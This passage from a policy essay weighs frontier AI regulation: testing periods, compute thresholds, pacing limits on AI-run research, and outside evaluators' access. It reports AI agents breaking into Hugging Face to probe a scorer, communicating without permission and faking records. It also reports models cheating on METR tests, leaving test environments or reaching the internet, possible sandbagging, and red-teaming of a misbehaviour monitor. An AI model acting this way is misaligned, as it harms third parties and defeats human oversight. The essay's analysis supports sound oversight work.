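The best first setting also rises, from six weeks to seven. Too little testing is now a worse mistake than too much, so the regulator should lean towards more testing until it knows more. The early rule becomes the better choice once only about 6.5% of the first year's harm recurs annually. In this example, the regulator gives up the 14 points as insurance against lasting harm. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes a precautionary principle of this sort, under which a government pays a premium to keep its flexibility while it gathers information.

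This works only if the early rule prevents the lasting harm. Six weeks of testing would not stop thieves from copying the AI model on the day its developer finished training it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, make a fuller argument for caution about irreversible harm. In their model, a new technology spreads through the economy and may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case some industries can't give it up. Society learns about the danger simply as time passes, and each year without a disaster makes the danger seem a little less likely. The best policy is to adopt the technology slowly and speed up once a disaster seems unlikely.

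Acemoglu and Lensman worked through an example with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, an expected 20 years before the disaster if there is one, and half of the industries unable to switch back. Full adoption took about 40 years. It took almost 60 when the technology improved faster, because greater capabilities also made the damage greater, and a short delay meant giving up little by comparison. They acknowledge that these times depend heavily on the chosen numbers. The times also depend on the assumption that people learn about the danger equally well whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans assumed instead that people learn from use, which is why he is much readier to recommend early adoption.

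Acemoglu and Lensman compare policies that resemble blunt and precise rules. In their model, companies adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A government could correct this with a separate tax for each industry, but it would need very detailed information about the damage in each. It could instead bar the technology from the most dangerous industries until a certain date and leave the others free. They prove that, when industries are alike in certain other respects, some version of this cruder policy is better than no regulation.

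Supporters of early rules could cite that proof, but it applies only in limited cases. The model assumes the government has no running costs, which corresponds to F = 0 in the testing example, where a blunt rule always gains something if there is any danger. The government also needs enough information to tell which industries are the most dangerous.

### Companies that shape what the regulator learns

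Among other important simplifications, the testing example assumes that t stays the same for five years, although AI capabilities change quickly. If the right setting moved unpredictably every year, last year's findings would not help set this year's rule. The regulator would know as little each year as it did in the first, so waiting would never be worthwhile.

The example also gives the regulator only one kind of rule, a test period. A government could instead make companies pay for any harm they cause. Gans's *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, which uses a separate model of uncertain harms, found that such liability works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. It leaves decisions about testing to companies, which know their products. But it does less to deter a catastrophe that would cost far more than any company could pay.

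The most important omission is that companies influence what the regulator learns. In the calculations above, errors are accidental and equally likely in both directions, but a company has good reason to make dangerous AI models look safe and very little reason to make safe ones look dangerous.

Suppose evaluators would discover the truth without interference, but a company with a dangerous AI model hides the danger half the time. After a reassuring report, there is still a one in three chance that the model is dangerous. The right setting then averages four weeks, but the benefits of a four-week rule would not cover its running cost at F = 20 or F = 50. The regulator therefore sets no rule after a reassuring report, and its yearly gain falls by half, from 62 to 31 at F = 20 and from 47 to 23.5 at F = 50.

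More frequent deception can make access harmful. At F = 20, if the company hid the danger more than about three-quarters of the time, a regulator that believed reassuring reports would do worse than one that never read them and kept its six-week rule. A more suspicious regulator would avoid this by keeping a rule even after reassuring reports, but it would need to know roughly how often companies deceive evaluators.

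Weitzman saw a similar problem in central planning. Producers have an incentive to distort what they tell planners about costs before a plan takes effect. Once it is in force, he argued, they can't really disguise the facts, provided that someone can accurately monitor what they produce or spend. This somewhat supports making rules first, because a company's conduct under a rule may be better evidence than its predictions about one. But AI regulators often lack accurate monitoring.

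Some economists have looked for rules that work even if companies don't share what they know. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) starts from the problem that the scientists and companies best placed to learn about a technology's harms often disagree with regulators about how far to develop it, and so have little incentive to report truthfully. It proposes a fixed tax on risky research and a hard quota on experimentation. No other policy would leave society better off if companies learned in whatever way was least favourable to the regulator.

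In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) extend the idea to a company that learns both by scaling up a technology and by letting time pass. The company may know more than the regulator, and it either ignores some of the harm to others or captures an outsized share of the gains. In each period, the regulator caps the technology's scale at the level it would choose if it ran the company itself with only its own information, so the cap changes as the regulator learns.

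A company with good news can't exceed the cap, so society sometimes loses a benefit. A company with bad news may choose to go slower, and when it does, society would want it to, because the company gives less weight to harm than society does. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the cap gives the best worst-case guarantee whatever the company privately learns. They also prove that, in a version with a finite number of technology levels, the cap is the only policy with this guarantee that a regulator would still want to follow later, even without a binding promise.

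This result matters for the rules-first view because it suggests that a regulator can set a sensible limit without first obtaining a company's secrets. It is also close to what Amodei and others mean by pacing. But the proof assumes that the company's interests are skewed relative to society's, not opposed to them, and that the regulator can reasonably estimate the benefits and harms at each level. The regulator must also be able to see how far the company has scaled the technology.

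## What each kind of rule needs a regulator to know

An outsider can fairly easily estimate how far a company has scaled up its computing power, but it is much harder to find out what the company's engineers recently asked an unreleased model to do. A regulator could therefore enforce some rules this year with almost no inside access, but could barely enforce others until evaluators were working inside the company. Setting a rule and enforcing it also take different knowledge. For example, a legislature can easily require companies to report serious incidents, but has no easy way to learn of the ones they don't report.

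### Compute thresholds

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, set its threshold for extra duties on general-purpose models at 10^25 training operations. California's SB 53, passed a year later, set one ten times higher, at 10^26. President Biden's 2023 order had also used 10^26, with a threshold of 10^23 for models trained on DNA or RNA data.

An outsider can estimate the total number of operations used to train a model by multiplying the number of chips, the speed of each chip, the share of that speed the developer achieves in practice, and the length of the training run. Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, and it achieves 40% of that speed. The total is about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is over the European threshold and under the Californian one. If the true share is 20% or 60%, the total is about 3 or 9 × 10^25,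 which is still between the two thresholds. Whoever built the data centre or rents out the chips knows most of these numbers, so a regulator needs the company's own training records mainly for models close to a threshold.

To choose where to draw the line, a regulator must also know how computing power relates to danger. Before he joined OpenAI, Dean Ball argued in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* that this relation would not last. Some American banking rules depend on how much capital a bank holds, and banks generally want to grow. But AI companies already want to use less computing power because it costs money, and a threshold gives them another reason to. Ball said an open model from Cohere outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many weights. This compares the models' sizes rather than their training computation, though smaller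 models usually take less computation to train on the same data. He also described researchers who merged existing models into a better one with very little new training.

Chips also keep getting cheaper. If the regulator raises the threshold to keep up with the largest models, smaller developers will soon reach the same abilities while staying below it, but if the threshold stays where it is, the rule will eventually cover much of the industry. Anthropic's framework of June 2026 also requires large revenue or research spending. This keeps the rule from covering as many companies, but it leaves out more small developers, since a small company with a dangerous model would be exempt.

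Ball opposed using compute thresholds to trigger regulation of models, though he was willing to keep them for reporting. He wanted policymakers to work out how existing law applies to AI, amend it where necessary, and speed up voluntary technical standards and shared practices for safety testing. He also cited the lack of obvious harm from advanced AI, a fair point in 2024 but no longer a good one after the breach of Hugging Face. His dilemma is serious mainly for a threshold that decides who may train a model.

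Watching computing power has some theoretical support. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured in human working time. In the model, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of task length. But the model assumes that better software depends on experiments, which also need computing power. That assumption is contestable, and it rules out a runaway process in which AI improves its own software without more chips, the danger many supporters of pacing fear most.

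A count of training operations also leaves out the computing power that models use when they work as researchers. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *how should you slow down ai progress if it becomes necessary*, instead proposes capping all the computing power a company spends on research and development, taxing what it uses below the cap, and limiting individual training runs to guard against evasion. This cap is closer to what people want to limit, but the regulator would need far more access to distinguish research from work for customers.

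In *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026), AI Futures Project thought interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to check this split if the penalties for lying were harsh, but it preferred auditors with extensive inside access. It also recommended tracking capabilities directly with a combined index of test scores, partly from private tests that developers can't prepare for. A company might train its models to do badly on those tests, but the group thought auditors could probably catch this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and using AI to review the company's work for signs of such training. For these checks, the regulator would need much the same access that compute thresholds were meant to make unnecessary.

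### Incident reports and security standards

To require incident reports, a legislature needs to define a serious incident and set a deadline. The definition can be broad, because the usual downside is unnecessary reports.

Incident reporting can therefore start before evaluators have access, but the regulator still has to find out which reports are missing. Hugging Face could report the attack on its own systems. *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) describes an incident that September in which an internal OpenAI model exploited a network misconfiguration and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI disclosed it, but outsiders might never have found out otherwise. Whistleblowers and evaluators are most useful for near misses like this, which harm nobody outside the company.

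Lorica, who is generally wary of new regulation, supports reporting serious incidents involving internal models but warns that publishing too much could help attackers. To avoid this, Amodei would publish the incident but give the sensitive details only to evaluators or regulators, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*.

Lorica found security rules for training the least controversial of the proposals he reviewed, because many of them are basic precautions. OpenAI has described cutting off live internet access during training, putting several layers of isolation around its models and using its strongest models to attack those defences. A regulator could require these practices without first determining how dangerous the models are, because theft and escaped agents are a problem at almost any level of risk.

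Checking that a company follows security rules takes inside access. After Anthropic delayed a major training run in late 2026, it moved staff to security and found and fixed more than 18,000 issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself*. The total doesn't separate serious issues from minor ones. But if Anthropic itself had missed thousands of them, an inspector who read only its written security policy would have had little chance of finding them. Inspectors need to examine the systems and try to break in.

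### Testing before release and the power to block

A testing rule has to name the dangers that testers should look for. Amodei's June 2026 plan would require outside tests of models above a compute threshold, covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three, according to The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026). To set the length of the tests well, a regulator needs evidence from earlier ones, as with the 20 business days.

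A regulator can easily confirm that a test took place, but will find it harder to check that the testers were competent and independent, and that the company released the same model they tested. Lorica compares private testing firms to the credit rating agencies that gave top grades to shaky mortgage securities before the financial crisis while taking payment from the banks that sold them. He would prefer something like Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation that uses independent standards to test how products fail. Mowshowitz says the major companies already test their models before release, often with outside help, so he doubts that a duty to test will change much unless the results have consequences.

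The power to block a release gives the tests consequences, and officials can easily enforce it because they will notice if a company sells a banned model. Setting the standard is harder. American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. For AI, AI Futures Project suggested as an illustration that outside assessors might limit each company to about a 1% chance per month of causing an existential catastrophe. It acknowledged that this is enormously high and that companies might have great difficulty meeting even that limit.

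Engineers can estimate an aircraft's risk from tests of its parts and decades of flights, but AI assessors would be estimating the chance of something that has never happened. If one arrived at 0.1% a month and another at 10%, a regulator would have no past cases to check them against. A government could also use such a flexible judgment to punish a company it dislikes, which is harder to do with a limit on computing power that applies to everyone. Amodei would restrict the blocking power to his four dangers and add safeguards against political favouritism. This would reduce the opportunity for abuse, but officials would still have to judge how much danger is too much. A legislature can create the power to block before evaluators get access, but officials are likely to use it badly until they know more.

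### Limits on what companies do with unreleased models

To limit what a company does with a model before release, a regulator has to know which uses are dangerous. It also needs records of who used the model, when and for what, to enforce the limit.

One proposal would make companies evaluate an internal model before using it to develop its successor. Lorica finds this fairly practical, but he asks who would set the criteria and doubts that a company's own judgment would be enough. He is less convinced by proposals that a model spend three to nine months in public use first, because public use may not reveal what the model would do with access to the company's research tools and training systems.

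AI Futures Project had suggested a similar rule in August. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least some months earlier, perhaps nine. It hoped the rule would let the public encounter new models before companies used them for research, and would delay the point at which a model could sabotage that research or shape its successor to share its goals. Lorica's objection does not affect those benefits, but it shows that nine months without an accident in public would be weak evidence that a model is safe to use inside the company.

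An evaluator could check compliance with a complete ban on internal use fairly quickly, since any use in the records would be a breach. Compliance with a rule that allows safety tests but forbids research is much harder to check, because the evaluator has to read what the model did and decide what the work was for.

### A speed limit on AI improving AI

The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November 2026 is one of these harder rules. It is meant to limit recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models. Anthropic and other companies have long used AI for small parts of this work, such as writing code to filter training data. A future model might build its successor with no human involved, and the successor might do the same. Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to allow that, and he wants the law to draw a line somewhere between these two cases.

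For the first 60 to 90 days, his proposal would bar a company from using a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. An expert agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Meanwhile, researchers could keep using older models.

The same wait slows a company more when AI progress is faster. Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days. Its researchers would be without the newest model about 12% of the time with a 14-day wait, and half the time with a 60-day wait. They would still have the previous model, so they would lose only the new one's advantage over it. If AI speeds up research so much that a new model arrives every 30 days, they would be without the newest model nearly half the time with the 14-day wait, and two models behind with the 60-day wait. AI Futures Project made this point about its own nine-month proposal, and thought it might win over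 people who doubt that runaway self-improvement is coming, since they would expect the rule to have little effect.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which Parekh says is already in effect. After training each model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it for research aimed at developing later models, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself*. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. The Straits Times reported that Amodei might lengthen the delay, but thought even a short one would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation.

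Writing for AI Futures Project, Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the automation of nearly all office work by about three and a half to five months. If Anthropic's 14 days applied throughout the period of fastest progress, he would expect a delay of about four weeks for office work and two for AI research. He also values the practice a company would get in using this kind of limit, and his rough estimates suggest that this practice is the main benefit of the present version.

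#### How anyone would detect a breach

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, by a software developer, objects that nobody outside Anthropic can see whether the company keeps to the 14 days, and that Anthropic itself decides where safety work ends and capability work begins. To check, an evaluator would first need to know when training ended. The company might declare training finished while it is still improving the model, which would start the 14 days early. The evaluator would also have to decide whether the model advances the frontier. The rule might not cover any of several small upgrades, even if together they amount to a much stronger model.

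The evaluator then has to find out what people did with the model. The developer behind Tech Trenches concluded that written rules are only requests unless software enforces them, after one of his coding agents twice failed to follow an instruction written in capitals. Anthropic could use software to block its research teams' accounts from using a new model for 14 days. An evaluator could then check the account settings and look for ways around them, which would be much quicker than reading every conversation.

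But researchers with a safety exemption would still have access. AI Futures Project thinks regulators would find it very hard to separate safety research from capability research, because most projects mix the two and the company knows more about its research than the regulator does. Research on how models work internally, for example, can make them both safer and more capable. For a related rule on safety research, AI Futures Project suggested making companies publish their code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that tried to pass off capability research as safety work would then pay for all of it but share the benefit with its rivals. However, companies might keep their best methods out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them.

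A developer could also get around the waiting period by buying training data that a customer produced with the new model. To prevent similar evasion of its limits on computing power, AI Futures Project would bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on their customers' data. Evaluators would therefore have to check the developer's purchases and training data as well as the new model's records.

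The group thinks auditors could learn, with some practice, to decide which of a model's activities count as AI research. They would also need the access they were promised. In his response to Amodei's November essay, Mowshowitz praised the commitment to embedded evaluators but complained that companies were not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators who can't see the research projects can't enforce the waiting period, even if the law defines it clearly.

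#### The problem of definition

Four weeks before Amodei's proposal, Lorica raised a more basic objection to plans to pause or ban recursive self-improvement. He asked whether using a coding agent to improve a training system would count, and whether it would count if the agent ran experiments and picked the best results. He wasn't sure what a ban would prohibit without a clear, enforceable definition. Naam, in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, notes that people use the term for everything from AI that makes human researchers more productive to AI that improves itself unaided.

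In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball, writing in a personal capacity, distinguishes weak recursion from strong recursion. In weak recursion, a technology helps people make more or better versions of it, as when railways carried the materials for new railways. In strong recursion, a technology plans and develops its successor by itself, which as far as anyone knows has never happened. Ball supports laws to keep people in practical control of AI development, but opposes banning weak recursion because it brings large benefits and AI companies rely on it for their safety work.

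This is clear in principle but hard to apply to a particular company. In November METR, which had extensive access to Anthropic, found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. Ball accepts this as good evidence of weak recursion, but points out that people may well have specified the tasks. If engineers set the goals while AI does most of the work, observers could argue for a long time about whether the engineers are still in control. Ball's employer would also benefit from a narrow definition.

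Amodei's proposal avoids part of this problem. An evaluator would make smaller judgments, about whether a model is significantly more capable and whether a particular task helps to improve future models, instead of deciding whether a whole company had reached full self-improvement. The definition of such tasks can also be broad as long as the wait is short. If the rule catches an engineer who only wanted help with a data filter, the engineer can use the previous model for a few more weeks, whereas a broad ban would leave the engineer with no lawful option.

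Setting the overall pace of progress is harder still, and a short wait with a broad definition would not do it. Mowshowitz reports in *Being Against Handoverism* that the computer scientist Boaz Barak believes some cap on the rate of progress is necessary but knows no good way to set or implement one. Mowshowitz also reports that Apollo Research, which tests AI systems, wants the government to learn how much of AI development companies have automated. That information would give the agency in Amodei's proposal some evidence for lengthening the wait.

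### Principles now, detailed rules later

A legislature can also act before it knows the details by writing a principle into law. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" with a rule that developers must follow a particular protocol when they test for dangerous abilities. A principle adapts more easily to new dangers, but it leaves companies less certain about what they must do and costs regulators more to enforce. A detailed rule may go out of date or encourage companies to follow its wording rather than its purpose.

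For testing, the rule would give outside testers 20 business days, and the principle might be that they must have enough time to find severe faults. A regulator could enforce the rule by counting the days. To enforce the principle, it would have to judge whether, say, four days had been enough for a particular model, so it would need to know what the testers looked for, what they found and what they had no time to try.

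Legislatures can choose something between the two, and their choice can differ for each requirement. They also have to decide who fills in the details. For example, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, and a separate code of practice explains how.

Schuett and colleagues recommended starting mostly with principles, having regulators and outside parties closely supervise how companies apply them, and urgently building up the regulator's expertise. They expected the law to become more detailed over time but thought some requirements could be detailed from the start. Compute thresholds and deadlines for incident reports are good candidates, since a regulator can apply them without judging whether a model is safe.

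They based their advice on the assumptions that the risks were poorly understood and changing quickly, that safety practices were new, and that developers were best placed to improve those practices but had interests that differed from the public's. They also assumed that regulators had limited expertise and access, that regulators could assess a company's practices better than they could write detailed rules, and that frontier developers could cope with legal uncertainty. They acknowledged that more detailed rules might be better if these assumptions are wrong.

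The assumption that a regulator can assess companies' practices is the most doubtful. Outside testers who had the finished model could not determine whether OpenAI's Astra was safe, and a government inspector may do no better. Principles also give well-paid lawyers more room to argue. Schuett and colleagues therefore paired principles with close supervision. If a legislature adopts only the principles, nobody will be able to apply the law.

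Principles suit the rules-first view because a legislature can pass them early, without knowing as much before it votes. But the regulator then has to see more to enforce them, so access becomes more urgent once the law is in force. For AI-run research, a legislature could combine a principle with a detailed rule. It could require that people stay in control of how companies build new models, and set a waiting period as the first detailed rule under that principle. The regulator could enforce the waiting period while evaluators learn what human control looks like in practice.

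| Rule | What the regulator must know to set it | What it must see to enforce it | Inside access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Roughly how computing power relates to danger | Number of chips, their speed and the length of training | Little, except in close cases |
| Incident reporting | What counts as serious and how quickly companies can report | Incidents that companies leave out | None to begin, some to find missing reports |
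| Security standards | Good current practice | The company's actual systems and how they withstand attack | Regular inspections |
| Testing before release | Which dangers to test for and how long the tests take | Whether testers did competent work on the model that the company released | The model and the company's own test results |
| Power to block a release | How much risk is too much and how to estimate it | Whether the company released the model | Little to enforce a decision, a great deal to make a good one |
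| Limits on internal use | Which uses are dangerous | Who used the model and for what | Continuous |
| Limits on the pace of AI-run research | Which models and tasks to cover and how long a wait would help | Training dates, account settings, research records and sources of training data | Continuous, by people who understand the research |

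## What outside evaluators have been able to see so far

A limit on AI-run research would need evaluators who can follow a company's research day to day. Until autumn 2026, outside evaluators rarely had such access. They usually worked with a finished model, some documents and whatever else the developer agreed to show them. The information-first and rules-first views both depend on access giving a regulator usable information, and the evaluators' work in 2025 and 2026 is the best test of that so far.

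### Reviews and tests before September 2026

METR had some of the closest access. In 2025, it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by the company's models. Anthropic shared internal documents, answered written questions and let METR interview key employees (METR, 2025).

In another review, METR (2026) judged in May that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models. METR found problems with the survey's sample size, questions and framing, and thought the results provided little information about the overall risk. A regulator could act on this criticism without knowing how dangerous the models are, for example by telling Anthropic to collect better evidence.

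Testing a model directly gave a less certain result. In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. METR wanted to estimate the length of software task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted cheating as failure, above 270 hours when it counted cheating as success, and 71 hours (95% confidence interval 13 to 11,400 hours) when it left those attempts out.

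METR considered none of these figures robust. Because its own test had not settled the question, it relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

OpenAI also had some control over what METR published. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says both sides understood that this review was only meant to protect confidential information, and that METR did not change its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight".

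Other evaluators have had less to work with. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* noted that limited access, information and time can make evaluations less rigorous. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release.

Evaluators can avoid these negotiations when a developer publishes its model's weights. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists studies that METR did, without company involvement, of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. In such a study, the developer can't limit the tests or delay the report, but the evaluators get no training records or staff interviews.

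### Investigating OpenAI after an incident

In July 2026, a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them. OpenAI then let three outsiders investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

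The evaluators agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, including which models took part in the incident, how the agents reasoned and whether they tried to hide their actions. The agreement didn't cover whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would help. A regulator deciding what to require of OpenAI would particularly want to know about the safeguards and fixes. OpenAI also set the period under review, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had said publicly that related misbehaviour began in May and continued after 13 July.

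The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, which had planned for two but invited them back twice. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts of the agents' activity. By the end they had about 1,300, including the agents' raw reasoning. They also analysed 1.2 million entries from the place where the agents had exchanged messages, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They couldn't search the company's systems themselves, but OpenAI gave them more data several times when they asked. They revised and expanded their report significantly after each return.

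The investigators took no payment, but they used about $400,000 in free credits that OpenAI gave them for its models. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work. OpenAI could remove any other non-public information, and it did remove some details about how it had trained and used the main model. The investigators stated at the top of the report that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

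The outside evaluators established that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the automatic scorer in their test worked. Hugging Face could examine the attack on its own servers, but it could not have read the agents' reasoning.

Even within the agreed scope, the investigators could not settle some questions. They could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. More than 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had deliberately faked. These fakes were small and easy to spot, but the investigators could not rule out that agents had also altered records without leaving a trace.

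The three investigators could not read all this material in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often accepted the point of view of the agents they were reviewing. The investigators found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them but were not confident they would have noticed. They also said they could not have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

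METR wants this kind of inquiry to become routine. In July, it proposed that companies systematically log such incidents and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, The Decoder reported. METR has since begun investigating incidents in which Anthropic's models left their test environments and entered other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

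### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised, and what they gave

On 12 September, Amodei published his plan for embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also expand outside evaluators' access (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic also began discussing pilots with nonprofits. Tom's Guide reported that the company had acknowledged that nobody had yet settled the standards for evaluators' access, reporting and funding.

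AI companies and outside reviewers had difficulty agreeing on what the reviewers could publish. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over publication because they feared that findings might reveal trade secrets, according to a Reuters report published by NDTV, *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Some of the information they wanted to protect was also relevant to judging a model's risks. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open.

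On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. It also encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. METR has the highest of three levels of access that Anthropic is developing.

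| Level | What evaluators can do | What they can publish | Evaluator named so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Investigate a narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| 2 | See more information | Findings without approval, but Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge publicly | None |
| 3 | Use access close to an employee's | Much the same as at level 2 | METR |

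METR's access still has limits. NDTV reported that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network) remain off limits. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* described these as subjects on which Anthropic can require redactions, and included only certain details of the architecture. The difference matters because evaluators can still take into account material they may read but not publish.

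Evaluators who can't see any customer data would have trouble finding out how people misuse a model. If they can't see the architecture, they might not learn that a new design lets a model do more of its reasoning without writing it down. The exception for legal advice is normal, but a company could use it to withhold an internal investigation by having its lawyers run it. These limits fit Mowshowitz's complaint that evaluators were not getting full employee-like access.

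SecureBio has much less freedom. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and publication rights afterwards. This gives SecureBio a reason to avoid a harsh review. Accenture's position is less clear. Anthropic had named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, but when it announced METR's access, it said its other partnerships were at an early stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture therefore apparently did not yet have the access that "embedded evaluator" implies.

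OpenAI moved more slowly. On 9 October, it said it was still finalising contracts with outside safety assessors and would announce details in the coming weeks, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. By then or soon afterwards, it had let some outsiders test an internal system. METR's *Updates* for 22 October describes how one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's system for catching misbehaving agents. They found several new weaknesses. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic earlier in the year, with similar results.

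### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Even evaluators with access to a company's offices and systems need employees who will explain what the records mean. By 1 October 2026, OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's side of the investigation.

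OpenAI said the three people it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Geo News' *OpenAI firings* (2026). After the three criticised the company publicly, its research leaders said an internal investigation had found a significant breach of trust that went beyond what the three had described. The research leaders denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns.

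The employees disputed this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him in a meeting that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed he was really dismissed because he had warned for months that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations, and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang wrote that the remaining staff would conclude that they could lose their jobs for working closely with outside safety groups.

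The public evidence doesn't show who is right. OpenAI has not published what its investigation found, and the employees can't prove what someone told them in a meeting. In their letter, the employees urged OpenAI to keep working with outside researchers, and OpenAI has said it agrees with the letter's recommendations. Balesni worried that the company would use the dismissals to end its relationship with METR. The joint work METR described on 22 October is some evidence against that, though much of it may predate the dismissals.

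Whoever is right, other employees may now hesitate before answering an evaluator's question. OpenAI's staff need a clearer rule about what they may say if the three did share too much, and protection from their employer if they didn't. A law could provide both by listing what employees may tell an authorised evaluator and forbidding the company to punish them for it. On 14 October, METR made a more modest proposal that developers allow private interviews with staff. This would help employees who are afraid to speak in front of a manager, but it wouldn't reassure those who fear a later investigation.

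### Who pays the evaluators

METR doesn't take payment from AI companies for its assessments and refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Philanthropy has made this possible. In 2024, a group of donors gave about $38 million to a joint project of METR and the research institute RAND, about $17 million of it for METR's part, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). By August 2026, METR had raised around $71 million in commitments over six months.

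Other independent organisations have grown. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI progress and runs difficult tests of AI models, received $8.5 million from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in April 2025 and another $22.7 million in October 2026. These are large sums for a nonprofit, but Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Not all of that money will pay for evaluation.

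The teams of outside evaluators working inside the companies are small. METR has six people at Anthropic, three people investigated the OpenAI incident, and one or two people tested each company's monitoring.

Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent. The OpenAI investigators used about $67,000 of free computing a day. At that rate, 250 days of work would have cost nearly $17 million, about as much as METR's share of the 2024 grant. Most work would cost less, because this investigation involved an unusual amount of data, but an evaluator that had to buy its own computing could do far less work. METR has disclosed that free computing and its work with unreleased models give it an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

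Accenture has a larger conflict of interest because Anthropic pays for its evaluations directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. According to NPR, their press releases about the evaluation work did not mention the conflict. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

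A company can influence evaluators through access as well as payment. Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. This pressure can affect an unpaid nonprofit as much as a consulting firm. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks the balance of power would change only if the law required outside evaluation and specified how extensive it must be.

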